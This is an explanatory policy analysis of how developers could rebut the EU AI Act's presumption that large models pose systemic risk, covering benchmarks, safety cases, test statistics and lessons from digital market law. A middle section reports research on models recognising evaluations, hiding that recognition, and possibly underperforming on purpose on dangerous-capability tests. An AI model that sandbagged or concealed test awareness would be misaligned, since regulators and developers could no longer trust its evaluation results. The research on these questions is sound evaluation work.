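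Another option is to use "effective compute," which multiplies the operations a developer used by an estimate of how much more efficient its methods are than those of a reference year. A model trained with 8 × 10^24 FLOP using methods three times as efficient would count as 2.4 × 10^25. Heim and Koessler consider this a better guide to risk than plain compute but much harder to measure. A May 2024 draft of California's SB 1047 took a similar approach. According to Pistillo and Villalobos, it also covered models likely to match the performance of one trained with more than 10^26 operations in 2024. The fixed reference year would have kept the standard from rising with the frontier, but the final version of the bill dropped the idea.

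Regulators could also base thresholds on loss. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November 2026 that AI companies adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and not cross each limit until they can better understand and monitor their models. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, responded by publishing Anthropic's figures. Unlike total compute, loss reflects improvements in the methods used in the first stage of training. But Kaplan points out that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches a model to write code and solve scientific problems, so a loss threshold would miss some of the same gains that a compute threshold misses. Providers would also have to measure loss on the same text for their figures to be comparable, and they could only forecast it before training.

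California will soon have to consider the same problem. Under SB 53, the California Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definition of a frontier model so that it applies to models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development". Its first report is due by 1 January 2027, less than a month after McCandlish's statement. The department said it would consider only public comments received before 1 June 2026, when outsiders still thought the leading models generally took more than 10^26 operations. But it can also assess recent evidence itself, and no published evidence bears more directly on whether 10^26 is still the right number than McCandlish's statement.

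Changing the EU's threshold would not solve the problem of old models, because a threshold low enough to cover an efficient new model will also cover many that were leaders years ago. Legislators could instead let the presumption lapse for each model after, say, two years, unless the Commission showed that the model was still among the most advanced. In the invented market, if 20 of the 30 ordinary models above the line were more than two years old, the lapse would raise the share of correct presumptions from 25% to 50% without missing any additional frontier models. This change would require amending the Act, because Article 51(3) lets the Commission change the thresholds but not how long the presumption lasts.

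## Can a developer show that a capability is absent?

How hard it is to rebut the presumption depends on what a developer is trying to prove. It might argue that its model is less capable than the most advanced models, lacks a particular dangerous capability, or presents no systemic risk.

Trailing the frontier is the easiest of these to prove because the developer only has to compare its model with the leading ones. It can give them all the same questions under the same conditions, and the ranking will be correct even if the test underrates them all equally. Proving that a dangerous capability is absent is harder, because the developer has to know the most its model could do for a skilled and determined user. Proving the absence of systemic risk is hardest, because the developer has to rule out every kind of large-scale harm, including kinds that nobody has thought to test for.

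Under the Commission's guidelines, the comparison can be enough for a rebuttal.

### Scoring a model against the frontier

*A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025) sets out a way to make this comparison. The paper, written for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, is not Commission policy.

The regulator begins by choosing benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks. They should be widely accepted, publicly available, varied, and hard enough that the best models don't already score close to full marks. As a rule of thumb, running a benchmark should cost no more than $1,000 and take one skilled person no more than three days.

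The regulator then makes a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, and puts the columns on a common scale. Principal components analysis, a standard statistical technique, finds the weighted combination of columns that captures the most variation between models. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the others, so this combination works as a measure of general capability.

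Finally, the regulator picks a reference model that it considers just advanced enough to belong in the class. Any model that scores at least as high has high-impact capabilities.

Hobbhahn and colleagues tried this on 33 models and four benchmarks in early 2025, using OpenAI's GPT-4o as the reference. The table applies their weights to GPT-4o and to an invented model:

| Benchmark | Subject | Weight | GPT-4o | Invented model |
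|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge of many subjects | 2.60 | 0.735 | 0.70 |
| GPQA-diamond | Very hard science questions | 3.27 | 0.439 | 0.42 |
| MATH-level-5 | Hard mathematics problems | 2.30 | 0.476 | 0.50 |
| HumanEval | Short programming tasks | 1.98 | 0.902 | 0.85 |
| Weighted total minus 5.25 | | | 0.98 | 0.78 |

The published threshold is 0.99, which differs from 0.98 because the weights were rounded. The invented model falls below the threshold. If its science score rose from 42% to 49%, its total would be about 1.01 and it would be in the class.

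The ranking is fairly stable, since adding random errors of around five percentage points to the scores barely changed the order of the models. But small errors can still matter near the threshold. Mistral Large scored 0.94, and less than two more percentage points on GPQA-diamond would have brought it level with GPT-4o. A provider therefore has good evidence if its model scores far below the reference, but a small gap could be measurement error. This fits the Commission's test for rebuttal, which requires manifest doubt.

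The comparison could also be much cheaper than the €2 million assumed for evidence in earlier examples. Running six benchmarks at the proposed limits would cost $6,000 and take 18 working days. Hobbhahn and colleagues would avoid most of this expense and time for weak models by testing in stages. In their illustration, a model that scored below 65% on MMLU-Pro would need no further tests.

### What the regulator still has to decide

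The method leaves the most important decision, the choice of reference model, to the regulator. Nine of the 33 models meet the threshold if the reference is GPT-4o, but only two do if it is o1-preview, a stronger OpenAI model. Statistics can be used to rank the models, but not to decide how far down the ranking "the most advanced" extends. Hobbhahn and colleagues chose GPT-4o arbitrarily, and by July 2025 they thought OpenAI's o1 or Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 would be a more realistic reference.

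The regulator also has to check that the tests were run properly. DeepSeek-R1, one of the best-known reasoning models of early 2025, came 31st out of 33, with 7% on GPQA-diamond, although DeepSeek had reported 71.5%. The model kept running out of tokens before it submitted an answer, and the team describes its test of R1 as broken. In the same results, Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, scored 73% on the hard mathematics problems, compared with 57% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The Llama score is almost certainly either a mistake or one of the few missing scores that the team estimated.

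These errors do not discredit what the team presents as a proof of concept, but they would matter in a rebuttal, where a provider that submitted the R1 result would seem to have an overwhelming case. Hobbhahn and colleagues propose that the regulator publish exact testing instructions, and that the regulator's result prevail if it gets a substantially better score using the provider's stated method. They also suggest hidden test questions, and point out that a provider that deliberately scores badly will put off customers.

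A single score can also miss particular strengths. In the trial, it accounted for 69% of the variation between models, and some of the rest presumably reflects such strengths. A model that was mediocre overall but excellent at biology could therefore score well below the reference.

### How the benchmarks have aged

The full proposal includes two more benchmarks that test whether a model can complete longer tasks with software tools. One is a subset of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems. OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) that it had stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified.

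OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model did not consistently solve. At least 59.4% of them, or about 82 problems, had serious flaws, such as tests that rejected correct solutions. Those problems make up 16% of the benchmark, so a model without inside knowledge might not score much above 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%.

Every leading model that OpenAI tested could reproduce the official fix or specific details for some of the benchmark's problems, so each had been trained on at least part of it. A model whose provider had kept the problems out of its training data could therefore seem further behind the leading models than it really was.

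Epoch AI now labels the SWE-bench Verified benchmark "Flawed". OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, but later estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken too. HumanEval may have stopped distinguishing the leading models even earlier, since Hobbhahn and colleagues thought it was plausibly saturated by May 2025.

When most models score near the top of a benchmark, providers of weaker models tend to be disadvantaged because they can no longer use the scores to show that their models are less capable. To address this, the proposal would update the benchmarks, threshold and instructions every six months. This is sensible, but the test could change between a provider notifying the Commission in February and receiving a decision in October. The rules would have to specify which version applied.

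### Adding a safety trigger

A model can be less capable than frontier models and still be dangerous. In *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks in General-Purpose AI Models*, a companion report for the Joint Research Centre, Vanschoren (2025) therefore proposes two triggers for classification: general capability, measured as above, and a demonstrated tendency to cause specific harms, measured with safety benchmarks.

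To save money, testing of every model would begin with the cheap capability tests and quick checks for manipulation and loss of control. A model that scored low and showed no warning signs would generally need no more testing, unless its provider intended it for a high-risk field such as medical diagnosis. All other models would undergo detailed tests for risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons.

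The first stage checks every model for manipulation and loss of control but not for biological or cyber risks, so a model with mediocre general abilities but unusual knowledge of virology could pass. A short biology test for every model would help, if a good one existed.

Vanschoren admits that safety benchmarks are immature. One survey lists 144 of them, but many are very narrow, and many use AI-written questions, which can be unreliable. Tests for cyber risk are fairly well developed, while those for manipulation and loss of control are at an early stage.

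They would also help the regulator more than the provider. AILuminate, a set of tests covering 12 kinds of hazard, measures how well a model resists requests for dangerous or illegal help. A model that explains how to make a nerve agent evidently has that knowledge, so a bad result can be evidence against the provider. A good result is only weak evidence that the capability is absent, because a model that refuses may have the knowledge and a good safeguard, and the Commission does not count safeguards when it assesses a rebuttal.

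The safety trigger also doesn't fit easily into the AI Act, which defines systemic risk as a risk specific to high-impact capabilities. The Commission could consider safety tests when designating a model under Annex XIII, but it would probably need an amendment to the Act to classify an otherwise ordinary model as posing systemic risk on those tests alone.

### Inability arguments

A developer that wants to prove its model lacks a dangerous capability can borrow the inability argument from safety cases, which is that the model could not cause a given harm even without safeguards. This suits the EU rules better than arguing that safeguards will work.

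*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) shows how to build a safety case for cyberattacks. The developer first describes a threat by its attacker, method and target. In the paper's example, a person with no technical expertise uses the model to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure, and becomes as effective as an apprentice in cybersecurity.

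Nobody can test this on a real power grid, so the developer chooses substitute tasks. The template uses "capture the flag" exercises, in which the solver must break into a practice system and find a hidden piece of text. The developer also measures how well people do without the model. Suppose non-experts solve 10% of the exercises alone and 18% with the model, while apprentices solve 40%. The model helps non-experts somewhat, but they still do worse than apprentices, so the argument holds for this threat.

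An argument that a capability is absent holds only if the test tasks resemble real attacks and the developer has tested the model thoroughly. Goemans and colleagues warn that evaluators may have an incentive to choose tasks the model does badly on. They recommend independent review of the tasks and of the records of individual test runs.

The template starts with the easiest attacks, on the assumption that a model that cannot help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones. That assumption is reasonable for human attackers but less safe for AI models, which sometimes succeed at tasks people find hard while failing at ones people find easy.

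Other papers set stricter requirements. The standard argument in *Safety Cases* (2024) requires the model to fail even after developers have trained it specifically for the tasks, and to remain incapable as people modify it after release. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) adds that the tests must cover every relevant capability, and notes that there is no agreed way to ensure a list of threats is complete.

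The absence of systemic risk is hard to prove mainly because the proof must cover every threat. The developer would need a successful inability argument for each one and good grounds for believing that it had missed none. Risks that are tolerable individually might also be unacceptable together, since ten independent risks of 1 in 1,000 make a combined risk of almost 1 in 100.

### What sixty failures prove

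Suppose a model fails a dangerous task 60 times out of 60. If its true chance of success on each attempt is p, the chance of 60 failures in a row is (1 − p)^60. The largest p that would still produce such a run at least 5% of the time is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 0.049

So the developer can say with 95% confidence that the success rate is no more than about 4.9%. When there are many trials, dividing three by the number of trials gives nearly the same answer, which here is 3/60, or 5%. *REIN* (2026), a paper on teaching language models when to abstain, applies the exact formula to repeated attempts at one question.

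A success rate of 4.9% is far from harmless if the user can keep trying. The last column below gives the chance that someone with 50 independent attempts would succeed at least once, if the true rate were at the upper bound:

| Trials, all failures | 95% upper bound on the success rate | Chance of a success in 50 attempts at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 4.9% | 92% |
| 299 | 1.0% | 39% |
| 520 | 0.57% | 25% |
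| 2,100 | 0.14% | 7% |

Sixty failures therefore cannot distinguish a model that would almost certainly help a persistent attacker from one whose true rate is zero.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies this reasoning to public safety benchmarks. A model that gives a harmful answer once in every 1,000 prompts has a 73% chance of giving none on a benchmark of 313 prompts. A benchmark would need nearly 3,000 prompts to bring that chance below 5%, and the largest one in the study has 2,100.

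The formula also assumes that trials are independent, and in real tests they often aren't. A developer might reach 60 trials by giving a model 12 tasks five times each. If the model either can or cannot do a given task, the repeats add no information, and the bound is 22%, the figure for 12 trials. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) audited zero or near-zero results that leading developers had published. It reports that OpenAI counted repeated attempts at one task, while Anthropic counted separate tasks with 30 attempts at each. Neither number can be used directly in the formula as a count of independent trials.

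Selective reporting weakens the result further. A model with a success rate of 4.9% has a 5% chance of failing 60 times in a row. If its developer ran the 60-attempt test ten times and reported only the run with the fewest successes, there would be about a 40% chance that the reported run showed none.

Even a large, honest test measures only how the model performs under the conditions the developer used. The same model might succeed on the first attempt with better prompts, more time or different tools.

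### How much better testing raises scores

Elicitation is testers' effort to bring out a model's best performance. Weak elicitation can make a capable model look incapable, as it did with DeepSeek-R1 in 2025.

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, measured the effect of one simple improvement, which was to let models work for longer. The team, mostly from the UK AI Security Institute, raised the limit on how many tokens a model could use per attempt and let it submit more than one answer. These are the average gains from raising the token limit alone:

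| Benchmark | Usual token limit | Higher limit | Average gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (computer tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (programming) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |

The FrontierMath result comes from only 12 problems and varied a lot between models. The usual limits on the last two benchmarks were already generous, so the small gains there do not mean that effort is unimportant. Allowing repeated answers raised SWE-Bench Pro scores by another 14 points.

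The cyber results are the most worrying for inability arguments. The team had data for ten models on 71 capture-the-flag exercises, with up to 50 million tokens per attempt, and all ten were still improving when they reached the limit. A developer that stopped earlier and reported the score as its model's ceiling would have been wrong. In these exercises the models learned whether they had succeeded, as a real hacker often would, but someone following a recipe for a pathogen might not.

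Besides allowing extra tokens, testers can elicit more capability by improving the software that lets a model use tools and plan its work. *Frontier Lag* (2026) reports that, on certain tasks, the evaluation group METR found larger differences from elicitation than between model versions. The paper argues that a capability claim that leaves out the elicitation is "really just a claim about a testing configuration". *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) reports that METR treats its own measurements as lower bounds, even though it spent two to three weeks of an engineer's time tuning the software for two of the models it tested.

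Elicitation also affects comparisons with the frontier. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models generally achieved more with large budgets. A small budget therefore tends to hide the leading models' advantage, which hurts a provider trying to prove that its model is behind them. It might help a provider with an excellent new model by making that model look ordinary. The regulator should ask for scores over a range of budgets and compare all the models at each.

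### Models that recognise a test

A test is informative only if the model behaves much as it would in real use, and models are getting better at recognising tests. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites results from the UK AI Security Institute for two Anthropic models. When the institute asked them afterwards, Claude Opus 4.5 identified tests 12.5% of the time and its successor, Opus 4.6, 45.5%. But Opus 4.6 raised the possibility unprompted in only 2.3% of cases, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5. A developer that looked only for unprompted remarks would have concluded that test recognition was declining.

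Donnelly and colleagues then checked whether researchers could detect this recognition from a model's internal activity. They trained an open model to add a particular symbol to its answer whenever it took a question for a test, without mentioning tests in its reasoning. The symbol let them check whether a detection method was right. None of the three families of methods they tried was consistently better than chance, even though the experiment was easier than real life in several respects.

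It is less clear how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), a review, describes one study of open-weight models that found little effect on benchmark results. In another study, models that remarked on being tested tended to behave more safely, and one model refused more requests because it was aware of the test. Most of this evidence is about safe behaviour rather than hidden skill, but refusals can lower a capability score, depending on how the developer counts them.

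The greater concern is that a model might deliberately underperform on tests. In 2024, Goemans and colleagues called this hypothetical and thought that models at the time were very unlikely to be capable of it. That judgement is now two years old, so a developer could not simply repeat it in a rebuttal.

One remedy is to train the model on good solutions to similar tasks, which should make an ability hard to hide. This works only if the solutions suit the way the model solves problems. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* gives the example of a model that solves physics problems best by simulation. Training it on algebraic solutions could worsen its results. Testers can also compare models of increasing size from the same family and investigate any unexpected drop in performance.

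### Arguing from forecasts

All this evidence requires a finished model, but a provider usually has only forecasts when it notifies. The European Commission's text of Recital 111 says that people may understand a model's full capabilities better once it is on the market.

A forecast can still support the claim that a model will trail the frontier, if the expected gap is wide. Take the earlier provider that plans to use 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP. Suppose its test model, trained the same way with 10^24 FLOP, scores 0.2 on the combined capability scale, and each tenfold increase in compute has added 0.6. The full run uses 23 times as much compute, or 1.36 tenfold increases, so the forecast is

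0.2 + 0.6 × 1.36 ≈ 1.0

If the regulator uses o1-preview as the reference, which scores 2.8, the model should score well below it. Even if the provider has underestimated the rate of improvement by half, the model would score about 1.8. If the reference is GPT-4o, which scores 0.99, the same forecast would not help the provider show that its model falls short.

Forecasting that a dangerous capability will be absent is much harder. Suppose the smaller model fails a task 60 times out of 60. That result is consistent with a true success rate of 0.1% or 4%, since both are below the upper bound. If the odds of success rise in proportion to compute, the finished model would succeed about 2% of the time in the first case and 49% in the second.

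Capabilities may not improve smoothly as models grow. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* notes that some seem to emerge abruptly, although the choice of scoring method can exaggerate the jump. Extrapolation also requires the models to differ only in size and in training or testing compute. A new architecture or a new kind of reinforcement learning in the final model would break that condition. Hobbhahn and colleagues describe predicting capability from scaling laws as "elusive", even though their own method relies on regularities between compute and test scores.

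### What could suffice, and who could check it

A provider with a clearly mediocre model should be able to prove that the model is mediocre once training is over. It could run the regulator's chosen tests on its own model and on several leading ones, which it can usually pay to access, using the same range of token budgets for each and submitting every result. The Commission or an independent evaluator could then repeat a sample of the tests, including some unpublished questions. If the model was far behind the leading ones at every budget, better elicitation would be unlikely to close the gap.

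A forecast with a similarly wide margin could justify a provisional exemption that would lapse unless tests of the finished model confirmed the forecast. Article 52 does not provide for this, but the Commission already makes its exemptions depend on the facts staying substantially the same, so it would not be a large change.

An inability argument needs more evidence and supports a narrower conclusion. The developer should set the tasks and the passing score in advance, train the model for those tasks, and raise the token budget until its scores stop improving. If the model never succeeds, the developer should report the number of independent trials and the upper bound on the success rate, not just a zero. Such results could show that a model is unlikely to give a non-expert much help with a particular kind of attack. They might justify lighter safeguards against that attack. They would not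 justify a finding that one of the world's most capable models presents no systemic risk, and it is hard to think of any set of tests that would.

The tests required for an inability argument also cost more than the comparison. Running 71 cyber exercises five times each, with a limit of 50 million tokens per run, could use up to 17.75 billion tokens per model. At an illustrative price of $1 per million tokens, that would cost $17,750, excluding pay for the specialists who design the tasks and interpret the results.

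The AI Office has few people to do this work, but the UK AI Security Institute's tests show that a public body can do it. Anthropic gave the institute two successive versions of its Mythos Preview model, and the later one was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated attacks on computer networks from start to finish. Because capabilities can differ between versions, evaluators also need to confirm that they are testing the version the provider releases.

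Private evaluators could do some of the checking. At a July 2026 workshop with experts from 19 organisations, the AI Office proposed scoring outside evaluators on their qualifications and independence. According to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, published in October, evaluators should know the relevant field and be free from the provider's managerial, financial or operational influence. The AI Office may still change these views.

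The proposal concerns evaluations of models already in the systemic-risk class, not rebuttals. The European Commission also kept it separate from the requirements for the scientific panel. But a provider contesting its classification has to meet the extra duties while it waits for a decision, so it may already be paying for an outside evaluation that could also support its rebuttal.

An evaluator that depends on providers for paid work has a reason to please them. The AI Office could reduce that problem by choosing the evaluator itself and billing the provider, though it would probably need new legal powers to do so.

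## What digital market laws show about placing the burden

Nobody yet knows how rebuttals under the AI Act will turn out, but the EU has used a very similar presumption to regulate large digital platforms since 2023. The UK regulates some of the same companies under a law that puts the burden of proof on the regulator.

The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) imposes duties on "gatekeepers", companies whose platforms other businesses depend on to reach customers. For example, a gatekeeper may not stop businesses from charging lower prices on other websites. The law presumes that a company is a gatekeeper if it exceeds certain user and financial thresholds, and the company may try to rebut this. Under the UK's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can impose comparable duties on a company only after investigating it and establishing that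 it has "strategic market status".

### The gatekeeper presumption

Article 3 of the European Union's *Digital Markets Act* (2022) sets three conditions for a gatekeeper and attaches figures to each:

| Condition | Figures that raise the presumption |
|---|---|
| Significant impact on the EU's internal market | EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion in each of the last three years, or a market value of at least €75 billion in the last year, with the same service in at least three member states |
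| A service that is an important gateway for businesses to reach users | At least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU |
| An entrenched and durable position, now or in the near future | The same user figures in each of the last three years |

A company that meets all the thresholds has two months to notify the Commission. It may argue in its notification that, "exceptionally", it does not meet the conditions. Once the Commission has complete information, it has 45 working days to accept the arguments, reject them and designate the company, or open a market investigation. It may reject the arguments without an investigation if they do not "manifestly call into question" the presumption. According to Clifford Chance's *First gatekeepers designated under the EU Digital Markets Act* (2023), an investigation can last up to five months. A gatekeeper's main duties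 begin six months after the Commission designates the service.

The Commission must also designate a company that falls below the figures if an investigation shows that it meets the three conditions. It considers factors such as the company's size, its access to data and how hard it is for users to switch. These investigations can take 12 months. If the company seriously and persistently fails to cooperate, the Commission may designate it on the facts available. Article 52 of the AI Act contains no such rule, so a provider below the compute threshold risks less by withholding evidence, though it could still be fined.

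### What the AI Act borrowed

Much of the wording is the same in both laws, but the procedures around it differ:

| | Digital Markets Act | AI Act and its guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Time to notify | Two months | Two weeks |
| Test for the company's arguments | They must "manifestly" call the presumption into question | The same, but only in the guidelines |
| Deadline for a first decision | 45 working days | None |
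| Procedure for strong but inconclusive arguments | Market investigation | None |
| Start of the main duties | Six months after designation | When the model meets the capability condition |
| Review at the company's request | At any time, if the facts have changed substantially | No procedure for a presumed model |

The DMA's presumption requires a platform contesting its status to prove its case, but the platform can carry on as before until the Commission decides, and for six months afterwards if it loses. An AI provider, by contrast, has to comply while it waits for a decision.

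The "manifestly" test also serves a different purpose in each law. Under the DMA, a company that passes the test gets an investigation, in which it must still demonstrate that it is not a gatekeeper. The AI Act has no investigation stage, so the Commission would have to use the same test to make its final decision. That could help a provider with strong but incomplete evidence, or the Commission could apply the test more strictly because it would have no later chance to examine the evidence.

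### The record of rebuttals

The Commission made its first designations on 5 September 2023. On the same day it accepted three rebuttals outright because, according to its announcement, reproduced in VLAIO's *Digital Markets Act*, the companies had given "sufficiently justified arguments". It opened investigations into four more services and closed them all without a designation the following February, as PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission closes market investigations on Microsoft’s and Apple’s services* records. The main cases up to early 2026 are:

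| Service | Main argument | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Gmail and Outlook.com | Email uses open standards, so businesses can reach users from any provider | Accepted, September 2023 |
| Samsung's browser | Few people use it compared with the leading browsers | Accepted, September 2023 |
| TikTok | It is a challenger with low EU revenue, and its users also use rival apps | Rejected, September 2023 |
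| iMessage | Few businesses use it to reach customers | Accepted after investigation, February 2024 |
| Bing, Edge and Microsoft Advertising | They are small beside their main competitors | Accepted after investigation, February 2024 |
| TikTok Ads and X Ads | They are small in online advertising | Accepted, May 2024 |
| X | It is not an important gateway for businesses | Accepted after investigation, October 2024 |
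| Apple Ads and Apple Maps | They have limited scale or use in the EU | Accepted, February 2026 |

The Commission accepted the arguments for 12 of these 13 services, which is surprising for a test that uses the words "exceptionally" and "manifestly". This success rate overstates a typical company's chances, because companies with weak arguments mostly did not try. But it shows that companies can sometimes rebut a presumption even when the test is strict.

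By May 2024 the Commission had also designated 23 services through the presumption, including TikTok. Together with the 12 services for which companies rebutted the presumption, that makes 35 services that met the thresholds. The Commission found that about a third of these were not important gateways, so the thresholds were right about two-thirds of the time, or less often if some companies accepted designations they could have rebutted.

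Most of the successful companies argued that their service was small compared with the leaders, but they had to avoid relying on market share, which officials said publicly they would not accept as a reason (WSGR Data Advisor, *Into the Final Stretch*, 2023). The DMA's preamble rules out arguments about how to define a market, which can take years in competition cases, but it lets the Commission consider a service's importance relative to the overall scale of that type of service. Bing could therefore point out that it was tiny beside Google Search without having to define the search market.

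An AI provider that argues its model trails the frontier is making much the same case. The DMA record suggests that this argument will work better than conceding that the model is among the leaders but arguing that it is harmless.

### ByteDance v Commission

ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, notified the Commission on 3 July 2023. The Commission sent its preliminary views on 26 July, ByteDance replied a week later, and the Commission designated it on 5 September. ByteDance then sued, claiming that the Commission had demanded too much proof. It did not dispute that it exceeded the thresholds, since TikTok had 125 million monthly users in the EU.

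The company argued that raising doubts, or producing prima facie evidence, should be enough to get a market investigation. The General Court of the European Union disagreed in *Judgment of the General Court in Case T-1077/23* (2024). It read the words "exceptionally" and "manifestly" as setting a high standard of proof. A company's arguments must show "with a high degree of plausibility" that the presumption is in question.

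This is still less than proof that the company is not a gatekeeper. The court said that requiring evidence that rebuts the presumption "once and for all" would be too strict at this stage. It also said that a company can answer numerical thresholds with evidence other than numbers, if that evidence relates directly to the presumption. The judges pointed out that if a company could contest its entrenched position only by citing the number of years it had exceeded the user figures, that presumption would be irrebuttable in practice, which Article 3(5) does not allow.

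The court then examined ByteDance's evidence on each condition:

- **Impact on the internal market.** ByteDance said that its market value came mainly from China and that its EU turnover was below €7.5 billion. The court held that a company can use money made anywhere to strengthen its position in Europe.
- **Important gateway.** ByteDance said that it had no ecosystem of connected services and that many TikTok users also used other platforms. According to the court's press release, the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Digital Markets Act* (2024), TikTok had nevertheless quickly reached half the size of Facebook and of Instagram, and young users spent more time on it than on other networks.
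- **Entrenched position.** ByteDance called itself a challenger whose rivals had copied its short videos. The court replied that TikTok had been a challenger in 2018 but had since consolidated its position, despite the copies.

The court agreed with ByteDance on one point. The Commission had dismissed ByteDance's low EU turnover as irrelevant because the company's market value was enough to raise the presumption. The court held that this was a legal error, since low turnover could support a rebuttal in combination with other evidence. The error didn't change the result because none of ByteDance's other evidence had succeeded. An AI provider is therefore unlikely to escape classification by finding one mistake in the Commission's reasoning.

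### The appeal

ByteDance appealed in September 2024, and the Court of Justice heard the case on 12 May 2026. ByteDance's lawyer told the judges that 70% to 80% of TikTok users also use several other platforms, so businesses can reach them elsewhere (Foo, 2026, *TikTok challenges EU 'gatekeeper' status at Europe's top court*). The Commission's lawyer replied that some groups of users might still depend on TikTok.

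The two sides also disagreed about what a company has to prove at each stage. ByteDance said that it should only have to cast doubt on the presumption at first, and could contest its gatekeeper status during an investigation. Wolters Kluwer's *Take a Big Basket, Everyone Looks Small*, a commentary on the hearing, calls this reasonable because a company cannot know in advance how much evidence it will need. The Commission emphasised that the company bears the burden of proof throughout, including during an investigation.

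In a non-binding opinion on 15 October, Advocate General Biondi, who advises the court, proposed dismissing the appeal on the points the court had asked about. Schrepel (2026), in *The DMA’s first opinion, and the case law it walked past*, reports that Biondi would keep the "high degree of plausibility" standard and require arguments to be "genuinely compelling, with no easily identifiable weaknesses". But if a company meets that standard, Biondi thinks the Commission must investigate before rejecting its arguments, even though the law provides only that it "may" open an investigation. The court had apparently not ruled by early December 2026.

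A provider and the Commission would both probably cite its ruling because the AI guidelines use the same test, although the ruling will not bind the Commission on the AI Act.

According to Schrepel, Biondi's opinion requires a company to submit all its rebuttal material with the notification. A platform can manage this because it already has at least three years of user figures. If courts read Article 52 of the AI Act in the same way, a provider that notified before training could never use test results from the finished model in its rebuttal.

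Schrepel, a competition scholar, criticises the approach for reversing ordinary EU competition law, under which the authority must prove an infringement and a company can offer new evidence in court. Schrepel accepts that the reversal comes from the DMA's design rather than a mistake in the opinion.

### The British alternative

The UK law has financial thresholds too, but they serve only as a filter. The CMA cannot designate a company unless its group turnover exceeds £25 billion worldwide or £1 billion in the UK. It must then show that the company has both "substantial and entrenched market power" and a "position of strategic significance" in a particular digital activity. It has to look at least five years ahead when assessing market power. An investigation may last nine months, or up to 12 for special reasons, and a designation lasts five years.

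The CMA began its first investigation, into Google's search services, on 14 January 2025. It published a proposed decision in June and designated Google on 10 October. It began two more investigations, into Apple's and Google's mobile platforms, on 23 January and designated both companies on 22 October.

Because the CMA had to make its own case, it defined each designation with some care. It included AI-generated summaries in Google's search results but left out the Gemini assistant, which it said it would keep under review. Under the DMA, designation triggers a standard list of conduct rules, whereas the CMA has to propose each requirement and consult on it. It was still consulting on the first requirements for Google search in January 2026, a year after its investigation began.

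### How long each route took

The DMA figures below run from the notification, or from the start of the investigation if there was no notification:

| Case | Who had the burden | Start | Decision | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | Company | 3 July 2023 | 5 September 2023 | 64 |
| iMessage, Bing, Edge and Microsoft Advertising | Company, with an investigation | July 2023 | 12 February 2024 | About 224 |
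| X | Company, with an investigation | 1 March 2024 | 16 October 2024 | 229 |
| iPadOS | Commission | 5 September 2023 | 29 April 2024 | 237 |
| Google search (UK) | CMA | 14 January 2025 | 10 October 2025 | 269 |
| Apple and Google mobile platforms (UK) | CMA | 23 January 2025 | 22 October 2025 | 272 |

Decisions under the presumption were about four times as fast as those under the UK procedure when the Commission didn't need to investigate. But when the Commission had to investigate a serious rebuttal, it took almost as long as when it had the burden of proof.

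The iPadOS case is the most useful comparison because the same regulator applied the same law. Apple's tablet system fell short of the end-user threshold, so the Commission had to justify designating it. The Commission found that iPadOS had 11 times the required number of business users and nearly enough end users, and that both groups were locked in. The investigation took only eight days longer than the one into X.

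The DMA is therefore fast mainly when the figures leave little to dispute. Moving the burden of proof to the company does not make a difficult question much quicker to answer, but it does mean that the presumption stands if nobody can answer it.

The table also makes both regulators look faster than they were, because it leaves out earlier work. Companies had two months to notify after the DMA began to apply in May 2023, and ByteDance met the Commission four times before notifying. The CMA had studied mobile platforms for a year in 2021 and 2022, so it already had a great deal of evidence when it started its 2025 investigations. A regulator that had the burden of proof and had not done such work would probably have needed longer.

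### Accuracy and litigation

The two laws' accuracy is harder to compare because there is no independent list of true gatekeepers. The UK record consists of three designations covering two very large companies. Google handles more than 90% of UK searches, so the CMA had to decide few close questions about who qualified.

The DMA record shows that a right of rebuttal can correct a threshold's mistakes. Without one, all 12 services in the table of successful rebuttals would have had gatekeeper duties. The iPadOS case shows why it is useful for the Commission to be able to designate services that fall below the thresholds. In November 2025 the Commission opened two more investigations of this kind, into Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services, and expected them to take about a year.

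The presumption did not prevent litigation. Apple and Meta, like ByteDance, challenged designations. Apple lost in July 2026, almost three years after the Commission's decision. The General Court held that Apple's App Stores for different devices were one service because they all connect app developers with users. It also ruled the company's legal actions over iMessage inadmissible, as Xinhua's *EU court upholds decision designating Apple as gatekeeper under Digital Markets Act* (2026) reported. In June, Euronews' *EU court partially sides with Meta in blow to European Commission* (2026) reported that Meta had partly won its challenge to the designations of Messenger and Marketplace.

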